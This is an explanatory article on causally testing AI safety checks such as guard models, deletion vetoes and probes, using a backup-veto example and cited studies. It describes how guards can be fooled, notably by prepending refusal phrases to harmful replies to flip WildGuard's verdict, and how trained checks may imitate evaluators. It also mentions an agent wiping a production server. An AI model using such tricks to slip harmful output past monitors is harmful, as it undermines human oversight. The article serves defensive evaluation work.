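# Causal tests of whether AI safety checks respond to what they monitor

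## Why an accurate safety check may not depend on what it monitors

A causal test of an AI safety check is an experiment in which the tester changes what the check is meant to track, keeps everything else the same, and records whether the check's output changes. Safety checks take several forms. A guard model reads a request or a reply and labels it harmful or harmless. A veto stops an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a database or a file system) before it takes a dangerous step. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, and a self-report is a model's own account of its state. Developers mostly judge these checks by accuracy, meaning how often the output agrees with the right answer on recorded cases. But a check can be highly accurate even if its output does not depend on what it is meant to track.

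### A veto that fires on a word

Suppose a company lets an agent clean up its databases, deleting old records as it goes. Deletion is harmless when a backup exists and can be ruinous when none does, so the company trains a veto to block any deletion that no backup covers. (The danger is real enough. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season, and months of work with it.)

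The veto is the *component*, the part under test. Whether a backup exists is the *monitored state*. The veto's output, "block" or "allow", is its *verdict*, which is a different thing from what the agent then does and from what becomes of the records. A *cue* is a feature that tends to accompany the monitored state without being it. Here the cue is the word "production" in the agent's instructions, and the company's log of 1,000 episodes looks like this:

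| | No backup | Backup exists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "production" appears | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| "production" absent | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the trained veto simply blocks when the word appears and allows the deletion otherwise. It is right in 190 + 790 = 980 of the 1,000 episodes, so its accuracy is 98%. It catches 95% of the dangerous deletions and wrongly blocks a little over 1% of the safe ones, which many teams would consider good enough to deploy.

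An engineer then flips a coin before each episode in a sandbox, removing the backup on heads and restoring it on tails. The instructions don't change, so the word still appears in about 20% of them regardless of the flip. The veto therefore fires in about 20% of episodes whether or not there is a backup, and its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as random guessing.

The problem did not show up in the log because the type of task causes both the word "production" and the missing backup. Engineers call a live system "production", so tasks on the live customer database contain the word, and the nightly backup job happens to skip that database most nights.

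The veto works as long as this arrangement lasts, and would have stopped 190 of 200 bad deletions. But this protection depends on company habits that nobody thought of as safety-critical. If someone renames the live system, or an agent leaves the word out of its instructions to another agent, the veto will stop triggering even though the records are just as exposed as before. And if someone repairs the backup job, the veto will keep blocking harmless work.

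### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model makes the difference between reading the log and flipping the coin precise. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model by four ingredients: background variables determined by factors outside the model, the variables inside the model, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables, which supply the noise. Each equation assigns a value to the effect on the left based on the causes on the right, so it can't be rearranged like an equation in algebra.

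For the backup veto four equations are enough. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- **T = U₁.** T is whether the task concerns the live database. The noise U₁ is 1 with probability 0.2.
- **W = T.** W is whether the word appears. To keep things simple, it appears in all live-database tasks and in no others.
- **N = 1 if U₂ < q(T), otherwise 0.** N is whether the backup is missing. The noise U₂ is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of U₁, with q(1) = 0.95 and q(0) = 0.0125.
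- **V = W.** V is whether the veto fires.

These equations reproduce the log. A live task without a backup has probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, which matches the 190 episodes, and some other task without a backup has probability 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01, which matches the remaining 10. The defect is entirely in the last line, where N does not appear on the right-hand side of V's equation. N does not appear in the equation of anything that feeds V either.

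The first quantity, P(V = 1 | N = 1), is the probability that the veto fires *given that* the backup is missing. The bar means that we count only the 200 episodes without a backup. The veto fired in 190 of them, so the probability is 190 / 200 = 0.95. Almost all of these episodes are live-database tasks, which are the ones that contain the word.

The intervention do(N = 1) replaces the equation for N with N = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. T still equals U₁, W still equals T, and V still equals W, so P(V = 1 | do(N = 1)) is the probability that U₁ = 1, which is 0.20. The same steps give 0.20 for do(N = 0). Finding a backup missing is evidence about the type of task, but removing a backup doesn't change the type of task and so doesn't change the word.

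A better veto would inspect the storage system and misread it at random in 2% of episodes. It would also be 98% accurate.

| | Veto that fires on the word | Veto that inspects storage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the log | 98% | 98% |
| P(fires \| no backup) | 95% | 98% |
| P(fires \| backup) | 1.25% | 2% |
| P(fires \| do(no backup)) | 20% | 98% |
| P(fires \| do(backup)) | 20% | 2% |

An evaluation that stops after the third row has almost nothing to choose between them.

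### Three kinds of question

The first three rows answer questions of *association*, about what seeing one thing indicates about another. The last two answer questions of *intervention*, about what happens if someone sets a variable. A *counterfactual* question concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, if the backup was missing and the veto fired in one episode, would the veto have fired had the backup existed? The answer comes from working out the noise from what happened (the veto fired, so U₁ was 1), setting N to 0, and running the equations again with the same noise. The word is still there and the veto fires, so the answer for this episode is certainly yes, although the interventional answer, averaged over all episodes, was 20%.

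Bareinboim and colleagues call the three levels seeing, doing and imagining, and they prove that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not settle the questions of the level above. A million more log entries would make the 95% more precise but would not help anyone find the 20%. Moving up a level requires either an experiment or assumptions about the causal structure. With a trustworthy causal diagram, for example, an analyst can sometimes reweight the log to get the interventional answer.

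A careful analyst could perhaps have spotted the problem from this log alone, because it has 20 episodes in which the word and the backup's absence disagree, and the veto's verdict matches the word in all of them. But the analyst would first have to suspect that word out of everything else in the instructions, and if the word and the backup's absence were perfectly correlated, the log would contain no such episodes.

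In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents in T-shaped mazes with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the pill was on, while agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position. The agents were hard to tell apart in the matched mazes, where each went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, agent B still went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was there, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536. When they set the floor independently of the pill, it almost entirely determined which way agent A turned, while agent B went each way about half the time.

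Déletang and colleagues note that manipulating the intended criterion is enough to reveal that an agent does not depend on it, but finding out what the agent depends on instead can be much harder. If a veto fires 20% of the time whether or not a backup exists, an engineer learns that the veto does not depend on the backup. It could still depend on the word "production" or on many other things.

### Why training produces such checks

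Training adjusts a component's parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures mismatches between the component's verdicts and the labels on recorded cases. The loss does not depend on why a verdict matches its label, so a rule based on the cue and a rule based on the state get the same score wherever the cue and the state coincide.

The result is known generally as *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when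 the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all solve the original task, so testing on pictures with the same layout cannot show which of them a network uses. In a medical example, a classifier that found pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

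(The trap is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues also recount how rats appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, which their eyes should barely register, until someone controlled for the smell of the paint.)

A veto can come to fire on the word in two different situations, which need different repairs. In the first, the veto receives only the agent's instructions. It then has no information about the backup except through cues, and the word is the best predictor available, so even the best training will produce a veto that relies on the word. The repair is to change the input. In the second, the veto also receives a listing of the storage system. It could then learn a rule that depends on the backup, but training may not produce that rule.

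*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyses this second problem. A training pipeline is *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. If the pipeline selects only on held-out performance, it returns an arbitrary one of these predictors. The researchers took production-grade pipelines for vision, medical imaging, language and health records and varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed. Held-out accuracy stayed about the same, but the trained models behaved differently on stress tests designed to probe them. So two vetoes produced from the same code and log might differ in whether they depend on the backup at all, and both would pass the usual evaluation.

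According to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deep networks that have several predictive cues available tend to use the ones that are simple to fit. A safety check may therefore respond to a single word in the instructions rather than to whether a backup exists, because the word is a much simpler feature. Establishing that a backup exists requires finding the right line in a listing, matching it to the right database and checking that the copy finished. Delzer and Bender also point out that validation and test data often share the training data's spurious correlation, so the inflated score persists through validation and testing.

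Training may not produce a veto that reads the backup's status, even though one that did so perfectly would score 100%, two points more than one that relies on the word. Only 20 episodes in 1,000 push training towards reading the status, and a large network can memorise those 20 and keep using the word for the rest. A veto that reads the storage listing but makes a few mistakes is no more accurate than one that relies on the word, as the comparison above showed.

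### The brake light

Researchers met this problem early in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images. The images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well in the recordings, the network learns to brake when the light is on. Its error is low on the training data and can be low on held-out recordings too. It fails on the road because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car brakes. If the same network is trained on the same drives with the dashboard covered, it attends to pedestrians instead.

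Their experiments made the point with simpler tasks. They added the expert's previous action to what the learner could observe, in a hill-climbing car, a hopping robot and several Atari games. In Pong the learner with the extra information had the *lower* error on held-out recordings and the worse score when it actually played. They also reproduced results from an earlier driving study by other researchers, in which one policy received the car's recent path and the other did not:

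| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Anyone choosing between these two on validation data would have picked the one with nearly twice the collisions.

De Haan and colleagues described the error using the do-operator. A robust policy must correctly predict the expert's action under do(observation), and only a policy that relies on the true causes of that action can do so. Setting the brake light on or off by hand does not change the expert's braking, which shows that the light is an effect of braking. To find the true causes, the researchers trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched on, then chose among the subsets by querying the expert or by running the policies and comparing their rewards.

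The problem persists seven years later. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists current cases in robotics: driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, policies that repeat their own last action, and robot controllers that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. The diagnosis is disputed, and one earlier work attributed the failures to a feedback-driven shift in the data instead. Each case has so far needed either its own fix or repeated, expensive queries to an expert, and no fix has been shown to carry over to another case.

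Reliance on a correlation can go unnoticed for longer in a safety check than in a driving policy. A driving policy's actions affect its later inputs, so its mistake breaks the correlation it relied on and the car soon runs off the road. A veto on the word "production" doesn't change the correlation between that word and the backups, so the check can run for a year with excellent statistics.

### The same pattern in current guard models

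None of this would matter much if real safety checks escaped it. The recent evidence is that many do not, though its quality varies.

In the clearest case, a guard can learn a shortcut from its training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited WildGuardMix, a widely used set of labelled prompts and replies. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 contain a refusal, and all of those are labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on this set can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety, even though a reply can open with an apology and then supply the harmful content. To test this, the researchers inserted refusal phrases into harmful replies without changing the harmful content. For 38% of all the harmful replies, at least one of three phrases placed at the start changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on that set, from harmful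 to unharmful. The guard had detected only 67% of the harmful replies without the phrases, so they reversed more than half of its correct detections. Neutral sentences in the same place had almost no effect. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe replies barely reacted to the refusal phrases. This fits the explanation by training data, although those guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways.

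Checks can also block harmless requests. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied defences against prompt injection, an attack that plants rogue instructions in text a model will read. Attack examples in the training data tend to come late in the prompt. The researchers gave a Llama 3 model with one such defence two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. The model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without the defence, it refused the second 4% of the time.

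Li and colleagues found that commercial and open prompt filters rejected harmless prompts far more often in a set full of trigger words, which are words associated with attacks, than in ordinary harmless sets. The gap was 49 points for LakeraGuard. But the sets contain different prompts, which may differ in more than the trigger words. When Li and colleagues deleted those words from the prompts in the first set, LakeraGuard's rejection rate fell by 11 points. Among the five filters, the largest fall was 30 points, for ProtectAIv2, and the smallest was under one point, for a filter that rejected nearly everything with or without the words. These smaller figures are more reliable estimates of the words' effect because the deletion changed only the words.

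*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) studied WildGuard, a guard that blocks harmful prompts, and found that the strongest marks of a safe prompt in its training data were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful prompts there tend to be commands. The researchers ran the guard on the same words in shuffled order to estimate how much the words alone contributed to each verdict, then subtracted that contribution. With the full correction for words typical of harmful prompts, precision (the share of blocked prompts that were harmful) rose from 69% to 75%, and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard blocked) fell from 94% to 86%. Part of the guard's score had come from these word cues, so a developer who removes them and looks only at the headline numbers may well conclude that the guard has got worse.

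*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) showed existing guards each prompt a tenth at a time and found that they often rated it as almost certainly harmful once a single suspicious-looking fragment appeared. The paper proposes a rival design, so this finding favors its own case. Probes have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words lowered the detection score from 1.0 to below 0.10, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance.

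*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can supply a near-optimal policy for each of a large set of interventions on that environment. This holds for almost all decision problems of the kind the paper studies, and the model becomes exact as the policies become optimal. High accuracy on one fixed distribution does not imply such a model, as the veto on the word "production" shows. The interventions in the proof include every local change to every relevant variable and every random mixture of such changes, but a test team will try only a handful, so it has to choose them well.

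## Drawing the causal diagram and stating the claim to test

"The veto depends on whether a backup exists" sounds like one claim, but a missing backup can lead to a blocked deletion only through several steps, and any of them can fail. A causal diagram lays the steps out. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs to it from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation in the structural causal model. For the backup veto the intended route is:

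**backup → storage listing → veto's reading → verdict → agent's action → fate of the records**

Each arrow is a separate claim:

| Arrow | Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Backup → listing | Removing the backup changes the listing | The listing is a week-old copy |
| Listing → reading | A changed listing changes what the veto extracts from it | The veto receives only the first lines of a long listing |
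| Reading → verdict | A changed reading changes the verdict | The word "production" outweighs the reading |
| Verdict → action | "Block" stops the agent | The agent deletes the files with another tool |
| Action → outcome | Stopping the agent saves the records | A scheduled clean-up deletes them anyway |

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out an effect that the arrow would only allow for.

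The diagram also needs a direct arrow from the backup to the fate of the records, since a deletion does little lasting harm when a copy exists. This makes lost records a poor measure of the veto, because records can survive thanks to either the veto or the backup. The type of task has an arrow to the backup and another to the word "production", and the word has an arrow to the verdict. The correlation in the log comes from this second route, which runs back from the backup to the type of task and then forward through the word to the verdict. If nobody recorded the common cause, the analyst draws a dashed two-headed arrow between the two variables it affects, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

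The tester must then say which arrows the test covers. Removing and restoring the real backup tests the first three arrows of the chain together, so if the verdict doesn't change, either the veto doesn't respond to the listing or the listing is out of date. Editing the listing by hand tests the veto alone. A team that wants to know whether its deletions are safe should remove and restore the real backup, and a team deciding whether to retrain the veto should edit the listing.

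A model can read a state correctly and still fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model move through a small grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes of its activations identified whether it held the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on states left out of the probes' training. But the moves it made at that point often disagreed with the preferences the researchers had inferred from its choices. After reasoning, the moves agreed better, although the probes' accuracy on the key and the door had dropped to about 89%. The inferred preferences are a weak standard for judging the moves, since before reasoning they predicted only 29% of held-out moves, with four moves to choose from. Three cases are more direct evidence, though only illustrative, because in each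 the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it.

### What "depends on the backup" can mean

The *total effect* of the backup on the verdict is how much removing the backup changes the probability that V = 1, through all causal paths: P(V = 1 | do(N = 1)) − P(V = 1 | do(N = 0)). This is 20% − 20% = 0 for the veto that fires on the word, and 98% − 2% = 96 percentage points for the veto that inspects storage.

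A *direct effect* is the effect that remains when the tester holds some intermediate variable fixed. Suppose a monitoring service adds an alert to the agent's instructions in 90% of episodes without a backup and in no others, and a veto fires on the alert alone. The total effect of the backup is 90 percentage points. If the tester switches the alert off, removing the backup changes nothing, so the direct effect is zero and the whole effect is *indirect*. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of the indirect effect, which is how much the verdict changes when the backup stays in place but the alert is set to whatever it would have been without one. A company that trusts its alert service may be content with this veto, but the veto will fail whenever the service is down, and a test that reports only the total effect will not reveal this.

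The distinction matters for any check that looks something up. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that can zoom in on part of a picture before answering a question about it. Their diagram has a route from the zoom request through the returned image to the answer, and a shortcut from the request straight to the answer. To separate the two, they replaced the returned image with a random crop of the same picture and measured how far the right answer led the strongest wrong one. In a model called DeepEyes, zooming raised the lead by an average of 0.412 with the real image and 0.359 with the random crop, so most of the gain came from making the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so the gain came almost entirely from the image. A veto that queries the storage system before every verdict could behave like either model, and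 its query log would look the same in both cases.

*Necessity*, *sufficiency* and *specificity* are different claims again. A missing backup is necessary for a block if the veto never fires when a backup exists. It is sufficient if the veto always fires when there is none. The veto is specific if nothing else changes its verdict. Two more vetoes show how far these can diverge. One fires only if the backup is missing *and* the word appears, and the other fires if *either* is true. Under the equations for the backup veto, the figures are:

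| The veto fires when | Accuracy in the log | P(fires \| do(no backup)) | P(fires \| do(backup)) | Effect of adding the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word appears | 98% | 20% | 20% | 100 points |
| Backup missing and word appears | 99% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| Backup missing or word appears | 99% | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| Storage inspection finds no backup (2% errors) | 98% | 98% | 2% | 0 points |

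The "and" veto fully satisfies necessity, but it would miss four out of five missing backups if they were spread evenly over tasks. The "or" veto fully satisfies sufficiency, but it blocks every harmless deletion whose instructions contain the word. Both are more accurate in the log than the veto that inspects storage, even though that veto is the only specific one of the four.

Specificity is the hardest of these claims to establish because there are endlessly many other variables to rule out. It also needs exceptions. For example, a veto on deletions should respond to whether the agent is deleting anything. In practice, a tester lists the variables that are allowed to affect the verdict and tests a selection of the others.

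*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) uses a formal definition in which one variable depends on another if changing the second changes the first in at least one setting of all the other variables. By this definition, every veto except the one that fires on the word depends on the backup. This is a weak claim, and one example is enough to prove it. Disproving it is harder, because the total effect is an average and can be zero even when the veto depends on the backup. A veto that responded correctly on some tasks and in reverse on others could average out to zero.

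### When an optimal policy must respond

Some of this can be predicted before any training. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) ask which variables a perfect decision-maker would have to respond to. They use a *causal influence diagram*, a causal diagram with a decision node and one or more utility nodes, which represent the utility that the decision-maker maximises. Arrows into the decision node mark the information the decision-maker has when making the decision. A policy is a rule that turns this information into a decision, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected utility.

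A policy *responds* to a variable X if, for some setting of the noise, some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

The graphical criterion has two steps. The first is to delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that gives no further information about the utility, given the decision and the other observations. The second is to look for a path from X to the decision that follows the arrows forward. If no such path is left, no response incentive on X is possible. If there is one, the diagram *admits* a response incentive, meaning at least one set of equations fitting the diagram produces one.

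To decide which arrows to delete, the analyst checks whether every path between the observation and the utility is blocked. A variable whose value is given blocks any path through it, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. In that case, the variable blocks the path only if neither its value nor the value of any of its effects is given.

In one of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and the utility is the prediction's accuracy. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the education, and the education affects the grade. Gender does not affect the grade.

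1. **Gender.** One path runs from gender through the prediction to accuracy, and the prediction is given, so it is blocked. Another runs from gender to the prediction, back to the high school, and on through education and grade to accuracy. Two arrows meet at the prediction, which leaves the path open there, but the high school is given and blocks it. The arrow from gender to the prediction is deleted.
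2. **High school.** The path through education and grade to accuracy contains no given variable, so it is open and the arrow from high school stays.
3. **Race.** The path from race through high school to the prediction survives. The diagram admits a response incentive on race but none on gender.
4. **The repair.** If the university withholds the high school from the predictor, no path from race to the prediction remains.

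Someone who looked only at the list of inputs would have guessed the opposite, since gender is an input and race is not. The incentive is a fault in this example, but the designer of a safety check wants the check to have one. Everitt and colleagues mention a system that should have an incentive to respond to its own shutdown button.

By the same criterion, training alone cannot repair a veto that receives only the agent's instructions, because no forward path leads from the backup to the veto's verdict. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair would gain from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it. Adding the storage listing to the veto's inputs creates the missing path.

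But even an optimal veto with a response incentive can be a poor one. Suppose the listing is wrong at random 2% of the time and the utility is accuracy. Take a task without the word "production" whose listing shows no backup. Only 1.25% of such tasks lack a backup, so the probability of a missing backup with a correct listing is 0.0125 × 0.98, about 0.012. The probability of an existing backup with a wrong listing is 0.9875 × 0.02, about 0.020. The listing is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, and the most accurate verdict is "allow". When the task does contain the word, the most accurate verdict for the same listing is "block". This makes the "and" veto the most accurate one possible. It is right 98.6% of the time, against 98% for a veto that follows the listing alone, but it fires in just under 20% of episodes when someone removes the backup at random.

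Changing the utility helps, because following the listing becomes optimal if a missed dangerous deletion is between about 1.6 and 2.6 times as bad as a needless block. If it is somewhat worse than that, the "or" veto becomes optimal. The diagram is the same in all these cases, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion cannot compare the strength of incentives. The analyst must also already know the causal relationships to use the criterion.

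### Why a trained component still needs a test

A response incentive is a property of optimal policies. Carey and colleagues note that using it to predict behaviour assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. But training often stops at a rule that is good enough without being optimal, such as firing whenever the word appears.

More training does not remove the problem, because several policies can be optimal on the training cases and behave differently on others. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result about systems that learn to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. Their example is a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgments. Even if all the engineer's labels are right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what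 the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem covers any training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally on the training distributions. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will imitate them. A veto trained on an engineer's labels could likewise learn to predict those labels instead of the state of the backup. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, so someone still has to test the trained veto itself.

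### When logs can replace an experiment

An experiment is not always necessary. If the log contains the right variables, an analyst can compute what the experiment would have found. The method is *adjustment*: compare episodes with and without a backup separately for each value of the cue, then average the results using how common each value is overall. With W for the word,

P(V = 1 | do(N = 1)) = P(V = 1 | N = 1, W = 1) × P(W = 1) + P(V = 1 | N = 1, W = 0) × P(W = 0).

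The word-triggered veto fired in all 190 episodes that had the word but no backup, and in none of the 10 that had neither. The word appears in 20% of all episodes, so the formula gives a veto rate without a backup of 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 20%. The same calculation for episodes with a backup also gives 20%. Adjustment therefore correctly reduces the estimated effect from almost 94 percentage points in the raw comparison to zero, without anyone having to change a backup.

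The formula is valid if the variables adjusted for meet the *back-door criterion*. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) states that none of these variables may be an effect of the cause under study, and that together they must block every path that has an arrow into that cause. The word meets the criterion because it blocks the path through the type of task, but the storage listing does not, because it is an effect of the backup. An analyst who adjusted for the listing would compare only episodes with identical listings, so a veto determined by the listing would appear unaffected by the backup.

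Adjusting for a confounder can reverse a conclusion. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026), a signal appeared harmful across 100 recorded episodes because static obstacles distorted the comparison. The signal's effect was +0.02 in the obstacle condition that made up 71% of episodes and +0.16 in the other. Weighting these effects by each condition's share of episodes gives an adjusted effect of +0.06.

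Adjustment fails if nobody recorded the cue. Suppose the company deletes the agents' instructions for privacy and keeps only the backup status and the verdict. In that log, the veto that fires on the word looks much like the one that inspects storage, although their true effects are 0 and 96 points, respectively. The effect is not *identifiable*, meaning more data of the same kind would not determine its value.

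A cue that always coincides with the state causes a different failure. If the word appeared exactly when the backup was missing, the formula would require how often the veto fires when the backup is missing and the word is absent, but the log would contain no such episodes. Adjustment requires *overlap*, meaning that for every value of the cue, the log must include episodes with and without a backup. Verma and Srivastava describe a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A system learning from those records might conclude that a crate must be blue for the robot to deliver it, and only a crate of another colour could correct that conclusion. Even in the original log the overlap is limited, since the 10 episodes with neither a backup nor the word account for 80% of the weight in the calculation.

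### Logs that reverse the sign of an effect

Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, turns these conditions into a check on agents' actions. CIVeX tests the last arrow of the chain, from action to outcome. Before an agent changes anything, it asks whether the logs can establish the effect of that change, given a causal diagram that someone has committed to in advance. It has four verdicts:

- **Execute** if adjustment is possible and the lower confidence bound on the benefit is at least zero, provided the cost is acceptable.
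- **Reject** if adjustment is possible but the bound is below zero or the cost is too high.
- **Experiment** if adjustment is impossible but the action is cheap and reversible.
- **Abstain** otherwise.

In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to make it faster. Query and write volumes, which the log records, affect both the decision to add an index and the time saved. After adjustment for these volumes, the estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds with a lower bound of 2.85, so the verdict is "execute". If the diagram also had a two-headed arrow between the index and the saving, the verdict would be "experiment".

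The benchmark has 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of work, including database migrations and restarting services. About half the proposed actions are harmful. In 840 cases a strong hidden factor reverses the sign of the effect in the log. For a harmful action, the factor makes both the action and a good outcome more likely, so the action looks beneficial. Helpful actions and correct refusals raise the score, while harmful actions lower it and missed opportunities lower it less.

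| Method | Harmful actions executed, moderate confounding | Score | Harmful actions executed, sign-reversing confounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effect | 0% | +2.90 | 0% | +2.76 |
| Trusts the raw association | 0% | +2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| CIVeX | 0% | +2.29 | 0% | +2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | +2.04 | 0% | +0.99 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | +1.43 | 0% | +0.99 |

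The percentages are shares of all cases. The method that trusts the raw association was perfect under moderate confounding but worse than useless under strong confounding, so its good record in the first setting did not predict its performance in the second. Claude Opus, given the same diagram and log summary and told to reason step by step, also executed no harmful actions under strong confounding, but it was more cautious and scored +1.65.

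The fourth row matters most because it shows that, without experiments, CIVeX does no better under strong confounding than refusing everything. The diagram correctly shows that the logs are inadequate, but all the benefit comes from the error-free randomised data that the benchmark then supplies. A real experiment on a company's database would be slower and riskier.

CIVeX's guarantee also depends on the diagram being right. Rovai tested one kind of mistake by removing recorded common causes from the diagram and putting a two-headed arrow in their place. CIVeX still executed nothing harmful, but the arrow indicated that a common cause was hidden. Omitting a common cause without drawing an arrow is more dangerous, because CIVeX would then adjust for the wrong variables and approve the result with confidence.

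### An early example of the whole procedure

Déletang and colleagues, whose maze experiment separated the reward pill from the floor, went through all these stages with simple agents. They first explored the agent's behaviour in a simulator that could rewind a run, change one thing and let it continue. They then chose a few variables, drew the candidate diagrams, estimated the probabilities from about 1,000 simulated runs, and calculated the effects of interest. Finally, they checked those answers in the simulator.

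In another of their experiments, an agent had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed, and a key lay in the same room. The question was whether the state of the door affected the reward by way of the agent's decision to fetch the key. Agent A had trained with open and closed doors, agent B only with closed ones. Both got the reward at least 97% of the time. The researchers tested the two arrows separately:

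| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| P(reward \| key fetched), as observed | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| P(reward \| key not fetched), as observed | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| P(reward \| do(key fetched)) | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| P(reward \| do(key not fetched)) | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| P(key fetched \| do(door closed)) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| P(key fetched \| do(door open)) | 0.513 | 0.996 |

Preventing agent A from taking the key halved its success. Observation alone makes the key seem useless to agent A, because the agent skipped it almost only when the door was open. The causal diagram has an arrow from key to reward for both agents, but an arrow from door to key only for agent A, since agent B fetched the key whether or not the door was open. Multiplying the effects along the path from door to key to reward gives an indirect effect of 0.23 for agent A and about zero for agent B.

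For agent A, the total effect of closing the door was small and in the other direction. The agent got the reward 96.0% of the time with the door closed and 99.5% with it open. A closed door makes the reward harder to reach, but the agent makes up for nearly all of that by fetching the key. An analyst who measured only the total effect would have missed agent A's response to the door.

Déletang and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. They describe the work as labour-intensive because a person has to think of the right hypotheses and experiments.

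## Changing the monitored state in the input or the environment

An engineer can test whether the veto depends on the backup by deleting the backup in a sandbox, deleting its line from the storage listing, or changing a sentence that describes it. Each change sets the monitored state to "no backup", but at a different point in the causal chain, so each tests different causal links.

The last option exists because many agent systems never show a check the raw record. Another model condenses the listing into a note, such as "last night's backup completed", and the veto reads the note. Up to the verdict, the chain is then:

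**backup → storage listing → note → veto's reading → verdict**

| What the engineer changes | Arrows tested | Arrows skipped |
|---|---|---|
| The backup, in a sandbox | All four | None |
| The listing | Listing → note → reading → verdict | Backup → listing |
| The note | Note → reading → verdict | Backup → listing → note |

Deleting the real backup in the sandbox has the advantage that the storage system updates the related information automatically. The file disappears from the listing, the total size shrinks and the free space grows. Any service monitoring the backups also adds its alert to the agent's instructions. Deletion therefore measures the total effect on the verdict, while editing the listing measures only the effect through the listing. If the verdict changes after the deletion but not after the edit, the veto must depend on something other than the listing, perhaps the alert.

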